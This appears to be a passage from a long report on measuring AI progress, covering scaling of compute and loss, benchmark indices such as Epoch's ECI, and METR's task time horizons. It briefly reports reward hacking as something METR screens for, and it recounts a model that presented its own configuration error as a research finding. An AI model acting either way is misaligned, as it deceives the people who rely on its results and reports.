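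A plausible reason for the difference is that in pretraining a model learns something from every token. In reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the result was right or wrong, which is at most one bit of information. According to Ord, the early gains were cheap because developers started with very little reinforcement learning and could multiply it many times before it added much to the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase is a major expense.

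Longer reasoning has a different drawback, which is that it adds to the cost of every answer. Its value also depends on the task. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. That is valuable when a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof or a program with tests. Without such a check, the user has 100 answers and doesn't know which, if any, is right.

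Epoch AI replies to Ord that these costs fall fast. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped by 5× to 10× a year, or by 13× on average. At 5× a year, an answer that needs 100 times the usual reasoning falls to today's ordinary price in 2.9 years, and at 13× in 1.8 years. This is a strong answer to the worry that reasoning models will stay too expensive for ordinary use, but a weaker one to Ord's point about the frontier, where a developer who wants the next gain has to multiply compute again, whatever its price. Ord's figures are also uncertain, because they come from one early model on one exam, and a score that can't exceed 100% has to flatten eventually. Better training methods could also change the slope, as Chinchilla did for pretraining.

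### Loss as a yardstick of progress

Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February. That is about seven times as fast, though the ratio ranges from roughly 4 to 10 depending on the fit. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in 2023 to 0.279 in mid-2024, stayed flat for three models, and then also dropped faster in 2026.

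Capability indices show no matching acceleration. Researchers at METR, the AI testing organisation where Cotra and Denain work, have offered a hypothesis to explain this, which the Swedish news site Techkoll describes in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use many tokens of reasoning, and the balance between the two has shifted over time. Benchmark scores could therefore have risen at a steady pace, driven mainly by one ability and then by the other. Part of the bend in OpenAI's curve could also be a measurement artefact, as Ord suspects, because the test set is small and comes entirely from OpenAI's own code.

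In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure. He argues that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he puts GPT-4 at a loss (log-perplexity) of about 0.91 and says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Unlike most benchmarks, loss has no maximum score that models reach within a year or two, and researchers can measure it before the later stages of training begin.

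The loss does have a floor, but nobody knows where it lies, and converting loss into compute depends on it. If the Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 applied to OpenAI's data, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would correspond to 2.7 times the compute with a floor of zero, 13 times with a floor of 0.5, and about 1,000 times with a floor of 0.7.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to a limit based on loss is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A limit set between o3 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

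Loss is also easy to make worse on purpose. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer under a limit could change the end of the training schedule, or train towards a slightly different objective, and lose little of the model's eventual ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z, because it assigns that letter a probability of zero and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers harder to align.

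McCandlish, who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief architect, says that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, as 机器之心 reports. These include models that advanced the frontier. The published estimate for Grok 4, a year earlier, is more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run, because better algorithms have contributed more than larger runs. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it.

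## Measuring machine intelligence with benchmark indices

Testing whether machine intelligence grows exponentially requires a measure of intelligence, and neither compute nor loss is one. Researchers use benchmark scores instead, but whether those scores can grow exponentially depends on the kind of scale they form.

### What "twice as intelligent" requires

Some scales only rank. The finishing order of a race shows who came first but not by how much. Other scales have equal intervals, so that differences mean something too. On the calendar, 1950 is as far from 1900 as 2000 is from 1950. But the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000, because the calendar's starting point is a convention. Ratios need a true zero, a point at which none of the quantity is present, as with length or compute. A claim is meaningful on a scale if it stays true under every relabelling of the numbers that the scale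 allows:

| Scale | Allowed relabelling of x | Example of a claim that stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks only | Any increasing function of x | A is above B |
| Equal intervals | ax + b, with a above zero | A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C |
| True zero | ax, with a above zero | A is twice B |

Exponential growth is a claim about ratios, so it requires a scale with a true zero, as in the last row of the table. Suppose a model series scores 10, 20, 40 and 80 in successive years. If the zero is arbitrary, we can add 100 to every score, and the doublings become rises of 9%, 17% and 29%. The yearly gains are still 10, 20 and 40, so a scale with equal intervals can show that the gains are doubling, but not that the level is. On a scale that only ranks, replacing the four scores with 1, 2, 3 and 4 would lose no information.

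Chess ratings are a harder case. Under the Elo system, a player who is d points ahead of an opponent has an expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, of

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Dividing the player's expected score by the opponent's gives the odds, 10^(d/400). The next table shows a player who starts level with an opponent of fixed strength and gains 200 points a year.

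| Year | Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 2 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 3 | 600 | 32 | 97% |
| 4 | 800 | 100 | 99% |

The same improvement in a chess player is linear in rating points, exponential in odds of winning and S-shaped in expected score, and all three descriptions are correct. A player rated 2,800 has odds of about 3,200 to 1 against a player rated 1,400, but is not "twice as good", because ratings have no true zero. Odds do have one, for a player who always loses, and 120 extra points double a player's odds against any opponent. It's reasonable to treat the odds of winning as a measure of chess ability, because winning is nearly all there is to being good at the game. The odds of answering an exam question correctly are much further from what people mean by intelligence.

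### Why single benchmarks wear out

The simplest measure of a model is its score on one benchmark, but Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, the test can no longer distinguish between them. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition. GSM8K was by then too easy to measure much further progress, and the mock AIME had been too hard to measure much of the progress up to that point. By August 2025 GPT-5 had reached 91% on the mock AIME, but it scored only 27% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, reports 98% on the harder fourth tier.

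Benchmark questions also circulate online and end up in training data, and developers can train for a test on purpose. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Falcon-180B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had almost the same overall capability but scored 54% and 84% on the maths benchmark GSM8K. Qwen came out a year after Falcon, when the questions had been public for nearly three years. It may have memorised some of them, or its developer may have trained it on more mathematics, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

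Even a clean score may reflect something other than the ability in the benchmark's name. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for this problem. If two benchmarks test the same ability, an estimate of that ability based on both should predict a model's answers to individual questions better than an estimate based on one. The paper also cites earlier evidence that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score.

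Benchmark designers also set a test's difficulty based on what current models can do. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, humans could solve all of its interactive puzzles and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports a score of 79% on the standard setup for Claude Fable 5.2.

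One model's score differs by 30 points between the two setups. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% puts Astra ahead, but Fable scores higher when both use the same setup. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra without naming the setup, so it is hard to compare with these figures. On the standard setup, the best score rose at least 79-fold in about eight months. It can now rise by at most another 27% before reaching the maximum, however much the models improve. Neither number measures how fast intelligence is growing, because the same models would have shown a much smaller rise on a test that was easier at launch.

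### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho and colleagues dealt with saturation by stitching benchmarks together, so that a new test takes over where an old one fills up. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach. It rests on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

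expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point, as two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, illustrate:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
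| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep benchmark separates models of similar strength well but saturates quickly. A shallow one lasts longer and separates them less sharply.

Stitching connects benchmarks through models that have scores on more than one. Suppose an old model scores 20% on an easy benchmark and a middle one scores 80%. On a hard benchmark, the middle model scores 20% and a new one scores 80%. If both slopes are 0.1, going from 20% to 80% takes 27.7 points, so the new model is 55.5 points above the old one, even though they share no benchmark. In practice, a computer estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. It uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or compute, so the method does not build in a trend over time. The data are sparse,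 however, and in 2025 the index used 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, or fewer than eight results per model.

The formula determines only differences in capability, so the zero and the size of a point can be chosen freely. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, or 1.16 times GPT-5's score. If Epoch AI had set the same two models at 0 and 1, Fable would score 2.2, or 2.2 times GPT-5's score. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds a similar index from 40 tests and sets GPT-4o at zero, so every weaker model has a negative capability. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves but that the intervals are meaningful, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

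### The November 2026 revision

Epoch AI used to calculate one best-fitting value for each model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version of the index that instead gives a probability distribution for each capability, difficulty and slope. Each model's score is the average of its capability distribution and is published with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because everything else is measured relative to them.

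Bogaart and colleagues use the distributions to estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. "More capable" here means having a higher underlying ability to do well on benchmarks, which is narrower than being more useful. The change of method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

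The revised index has a weakness in how it handles perfect scores. The distribution it uses for test scores cannot produce exactly 100%, so Epoch AI first lowers perfect scores to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. It could do so because small differences in score near 100% correspond to large differences in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22 points. The index also assumes less random variation in scores near 0% and 100%. If scores on a benchmark vary by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, they vary by only 2 around an expected 99%. A model's other scores reduce the effect on its estimate, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of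 its scores lie between 10% and 90%. But perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, whose estimates matter most for the trend.

### A straight line that became steeper

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 on its release in November 2026, five points above the previous high, GPT-6 Astra's 169. (Anthropic's in-house version of the index puts Fable about five points higher, and Google DeepMind has a capability index of its own.)

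Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable lies above the earlier trend for reasoning models but is only one data point. A rough check agrees, since growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have brought the record to about 168 by early November 2026. Scores also change as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166, three points below its November score. That difference equals about two and a half months of progress at the current pace.

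Taken at face value, the trend is linear rather than exponential. Growth accelerated from 6 to 14 points a year, but if the gains were growing exponentially, the next rate would be about 33 points a year, and Epoch AI still describes the period since 2024 as a straight line. This fits Altman's view that intelligence follows the logarithm of the resources put into it, and the relation Ho and colleagues found between capability and the logarithm of compute.

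The index resembles a chess rating, however, in that a steady gain in ECI points also multiplies the odds, defined here as the expected score divided by one minus that score. A gain of 14 points multiplies the odds by e^(14α), where α depends on the benchmark. This factor is about 3 on WeirdML and 19 on ARC-AGI. In chess, a given rating gain multiplies the odds by the same factor against every opponent, but the ECI factor varies by benchmark, so there is no single exponential rate to report.

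One can even rewrite the whole index so that capability grows exponentially. Choose any positive number c, and define s = e^(C/c) and d = e^(D/c). The formula becomes

expected score = s^(cα) / (s^(cα) + d^(cα))

This predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark. The new capability s has a true zero, at which a model gets nothing right, and it grows by a factor of e^(14/c) each year. With c = 20 it doubles every year, and with c = 5 it grows 16-fold. Benchmark scores can't be used to choose among these versions and the original, because all of them predict the same scores. The ECI therefore doesn't refute exponential growth in intelligence, but anyone who uses it to claim such growth has chosen both the exponential shape and the doubling time. A measure from outside the index could supply both. Epoch AI observed, for example, that when the index launched, a gain of about 5 points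 corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete.

The steeper slope is better evidence, because for any c the growth rate of s also rises by a factor of 2.3. But the change could partly come from the tests. Epoch AI assumes that all benchmarks follow the same S-curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. If progress on newer benchmarks follows a different curve, the line can bend where they replace older ones, even if the models improve steadily.

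A model's ranking also depends on the index's mix of subjects. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and scores 170 on mathematics. On software engineering, it trails Fable by 164 to 167, so an index with more programming tests could put Fable first. Reasoning models are especially strong at mathematics and programming, so adding tests in these subjects favours them over earlier models. Epoch AI could check for this effect by refitting the index with a fixed mix of subjects, or with only benchmarks that existed before the models it scores.

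### The index against real work

Epoch AI has also tested leading models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own tasks and failed on all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial in October 2026 with six models and five categories of work. Graders scored the models against lists of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

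A human who submitted any of this work would have had to revise it or start again. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it produced a chart too crowded to read easily. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

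In November Epoch AI repeated the test with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the ECI. A model can therefore top the index and still produce work that a human needs to check and repair. The result is weaker evidence of how quickly that is changing. The trial covers one small organisation, whose staff set the standard for their own jobs. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and has since partly automated that step. If a test drops tasks once models master them, its average score can stay low for years while automation spreads.

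When a task requires everything to be right, a model can improve a great deal on each requirement before it often meets all of them, so its progress shows late. The same is true of tasks with many steps. People could therefore keep doing a task for a long time while models improve steadily on an index, and then hand it over fairly suddenly.

Results on freelance projects are similar and cover a wider range of work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of paid projects, from architecture to video animation, on which human judges find an AI agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that sixfold rise came from better software around the models. Another rise by the same factor would bring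 the rate to 100%, but even then AI could not necessarily replace the freelancers entirely. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, whereas most jobs also involve finding out what needs doing.

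## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

The ECI has no true zero, so it cannot show whether capability doubles. METR, the AI testing organisation, measures capability in time, which does have a true zero. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's score, called its time horizon, is the length of task it completes in about half of its attempts. A two-hour time horizon is double a one-hour time horizon, whatever unit of time is used. Time horizons provide the main evidence for the third premise, that capability grows exponentially.

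### From timed experts to a horizon

The suite METR used until late 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. A short task might be to look up a fact, and a long one to debug a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores every attempt as a success or failure.

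METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation turns these tasks into a horizon. METR first hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they attempt the tasks. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, METR multiplies the times and takes the cube root, which gives two hours. A typical task has about four human attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

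METR then connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the job. Finally METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the probability of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and k the steepness of the curve. When t equals h the fraction in the bracket is 1 and p is one half. The odds of success are (h/t)ᵏ, so the curve is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. (This S-curve describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths, and has nothing to do with whether progress over time is S-shaped.)

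Take GPT-5, whose 50% horizon METR put at 214 minutes in January 2026. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that k is 1, so that halving the length of a task doubles the odds:

| Task length | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 8 | 89% |
| 54 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 107 minutes | 2 | 67% |
| 214 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| 7.1 hours | 0.5 | 33% |
| 14.3 hours | 0.25 | 20% |

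The 50% horizon is about three and a half hours and the 80% horizon is 54 minutes. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be just over two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to time accurately, and because a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A 50% chance of success could mean that a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves each task half the time. Actual results fall between these two cases. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian find that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from METR's curve if runs were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore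 helps less than the probability suggests.

### What the horizon does not mean

A horizon of three and a half hours measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though it is often taken to mean that the model can work alone for that long. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they look up less and often write a program in one go. A model might therefore finish a task that takes a person three hours in well under an hour. A model might also run all night without finishing a one-hour task.

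METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The tasks it counts as long can't be divided so easily.

METR compares models with competent contractors who come to each problem without knowing the code or the earlier discussions about it, much like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who has worked on the same software for years might need a fraction of the time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day. In other fields the horizon may be far longer or shorter, and METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

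### From seven months to under four

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time a task took people strongly predicted whether a model would complete it. Models at the time almost always completed tasks that took people under four minutes. For the best models since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted these data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

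In January 2026 METR revised the suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports a faster recent trend:

| Tasks used | Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 170 | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Original 170 | 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Revised 228 | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Original 170 | 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| Revised 228 | 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

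METR rounds 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. The table shows that growth speeds up on either set of tasks, and how much the results depend on which set is used. The revision cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The 95% interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, and the estimates since 2024 are based on even fewer models.

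The ECI implies a similar doubling time. It has recently risen by 14 points a year, and about 5 points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. That works out to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. The agreement is reassuring, though the conversion from points to doublings comes from METR's data.

Models then became too capable for the suite to measure well. Cotra, who had since joined METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) how this affected her forecast. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR put its horizon at around 12 hours. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by December.

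The 12-hour figure has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a span equal to 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The interval is wide because the suite has too few long tasks that the model fails, and METR needs enough failures to estimate the task length at which the model fails half the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

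In November, METR described its next suite, which includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this progress is also becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks of about a working week. If a working week means 40 hours, the central estimate in November already matched Cotra's upper estimate for December.

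A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) had already interpreted the January figures as roughly tenfold annual growth, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of developers' compute and could no longer grow so quickly. The November figure does not show this slowdown yet. It also does not show that growth is still accelerating, because the January estimate for models since 2024 was already faster, with a doubling every 89 days.

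Forecasts of the time horizon depend heavily on the growth rate they assume. In 2025 METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, or about 167 working hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of roughly one hour in February 2025. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 7.4 doublings, and at seven months per doubling the horizon would reach that length in mid-2029. Starting from 40 hours in autumn 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, it would do so around the middle of 2027. Both dates assume a constant growth rate, which the past three years give little reason to expect.

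### The S-curve that models outgrew

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that an S-curve fits the same data as well or better. They took METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a logistic curve to the horizon itself. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. They presented the S-curve as a competing hypothesis, accepted that exponential growth might well continue, and wrote that data alone could not rule out either view.

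The difference in errors means less than it appears to, because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% error on a model with a 170-minute horizon adds 289 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating an early GPT-4 by a factor of two, at 10 minutes instead of 5, adds 25. The newest models therefore determine almost the entire curve. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage errors count equally, so the older models matter too. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits minimise different quantities and are not directly comparable.

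METR replies that a logistic curve is a poor choice as long as growth shows no sign of slowing, because small changes in the early data then produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Oil forecasters had the same difficulty. But Ge and colleagues put the turning point in the past, which makes their curve easier to test than most.

A logistic curve's growth begins to slow when it reaches half its ceiling, which the fitted curve did on 6 June 2025. On the original tasks, METR's estimates on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The fitted curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes at its turning point, with a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the fit, and in December 2025 METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for it on the original tasks. That was above the ceiling,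 but the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the estimate did not rule out that ceiling.

Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the curve. Its 12-hour estimate comes from the revised tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about five hours, which is roughly the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Results on individual tasks also count against the curve. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. By November models were completing week-long tasks, about twelve times the original ceiling, so the simple S-curve's forecast of where growth would stop had failed within months.

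Ge and colleagues also proposed a second formula, which has held up better:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" stands for what a model can do without extended reasoning, and "reasoning" for what training in reasoning adds. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. In this fit, the base curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its own in June 2026. Multiplying S-curves that start at different times can produce growth that looks exponential, much like Kurzweil's succession of computing technologies, but the growth stops once new curves stop arriving.

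This version is harder to refute. Reasoning reaches half its maximum at its turning point, so it could add at most one more doubling to the horizon after June 2026. The November results came too soon after that date for a decisive test, and METR had changed the tasks in between. If the horizon keeps doubling every few months through 2027, the two-part formula will have failed too, unless someone adds a third S-curve for a newer technique. Adding a curve whenever growth continues makes the formula fit past data well, but forecasters can't use it to predict growth without knowing whether another technique will come.

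### Equal multiples, unequal difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on the results of 26 models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible one:

log-odds of success = αⱼ − β × f(log₂ t)

The ability of model j is αⱼ, and β is a positive constant. The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI, and it has the same shape for every model. METR assumes that f is a straight line. In the data, f is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is barely harder for a model than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

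Suppose each doubling of length in the flat stretch adds only a quarter as much difficulty as elsewhere. An improvement that would normally double a model's horizon then multiplies it by 2⁴, or 16. Models of the GPT-4 generation, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, fall in this stretch, and for some of them the new estimates lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. To check whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their formulas to some families of tasks and predicted results on the others. The new formulas did better on average than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures.

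None of this overturns the exponential trend. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so its method doesn't assume exponential growth, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the trend. Unexpectedly, they also found that their estimates of ability, αⱼ, once rescaled, were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, with a correlation measure (R²) of 0.996. METR's chart may in effect show ability on an abstract scale labeled in minutes.

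This matters for the third premise because a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart means both exponential growth in task length and roughly linear growth in αⱼ. Minutes are a reasonable unit, since employers pay for work by the hour, but the growth is exponential because of this choice of unit.

The flat stretch is also a reason to doubt that f stays straight beyond 30 hours. Nobody knows whether it does, and fitting a straight line would hide any change in slope. If difficulty hardly rises between a day's work and a month's, a modest improvement in models could move the horizon from one to the other. If it rises steeply over that range, perhaps because long projects need planning that short ones don't, the horizon could stall even while models improve as fast as before.

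### Uncertain clocks

The human times are also uncertain, particularly for the long tasks that now matter most. METR's January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed and timed only five of the 31. The other times are estimates. The additional tasks did narrow the uncertainty, lowering the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

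The results of a few tasks can change the estimated horizon a lot. If a model solves 14 of 19 long tasks, its odds of success are 14 to 5, or 2.8. Two fewer successes would lower the odds to 1.7, and two more would raise them to 5.3. If these tasks alone determined the horizon, and k were 1, the highest estimate would be about three times the lowest. Shorter tasks make the estimate more stable, but this effect weakens as models come to solve nearly all of them.

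In November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* tested how the results change when the human times are treated as uncertain. METR's averages exclude failed attempts, and some are based on very few successful ones. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

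The two results are compatible because, as with estimates of training compute, an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the slope of the trend. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length changes the doubling time. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks. Their times would then be shorter than the people who did the easy tasks would have needed, and the newest models' horizons would be underestimated. Whether this happened can't be determined from METR's public data.

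Even that would probably not change the trend much, because a bias has to be very large to matter beside a ninetyfold increase. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings. If the professionals on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those on the shortest, the true rise would be 7.5 doublings and the doubling time about 13% shorter. The exact horizon of any one model is much less reliable, and a claim that a model has passed 40 hours could easily be off by a factor of two.

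### Where length says little about difficulty

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI progress, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis make a more basic objection, that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. The objection is weak within METR's suite, where human time predicts the models' results well apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, but it is much stronger elsewhere.

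Nguyen and Fithian cite two cases in which human time had a low correlation with AI success. METR's own researchers found this when they applied the method to understanding videos. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing, later found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Their 2026 study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of tasks from across the labour market.

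METR's formula shows what follows when length predicts little. Suppose two fields in which a model has the same four-hour horizon but the steepness k differs:

| | k = 1 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 24-minute task | 91% | 56% |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 9% | 44% |
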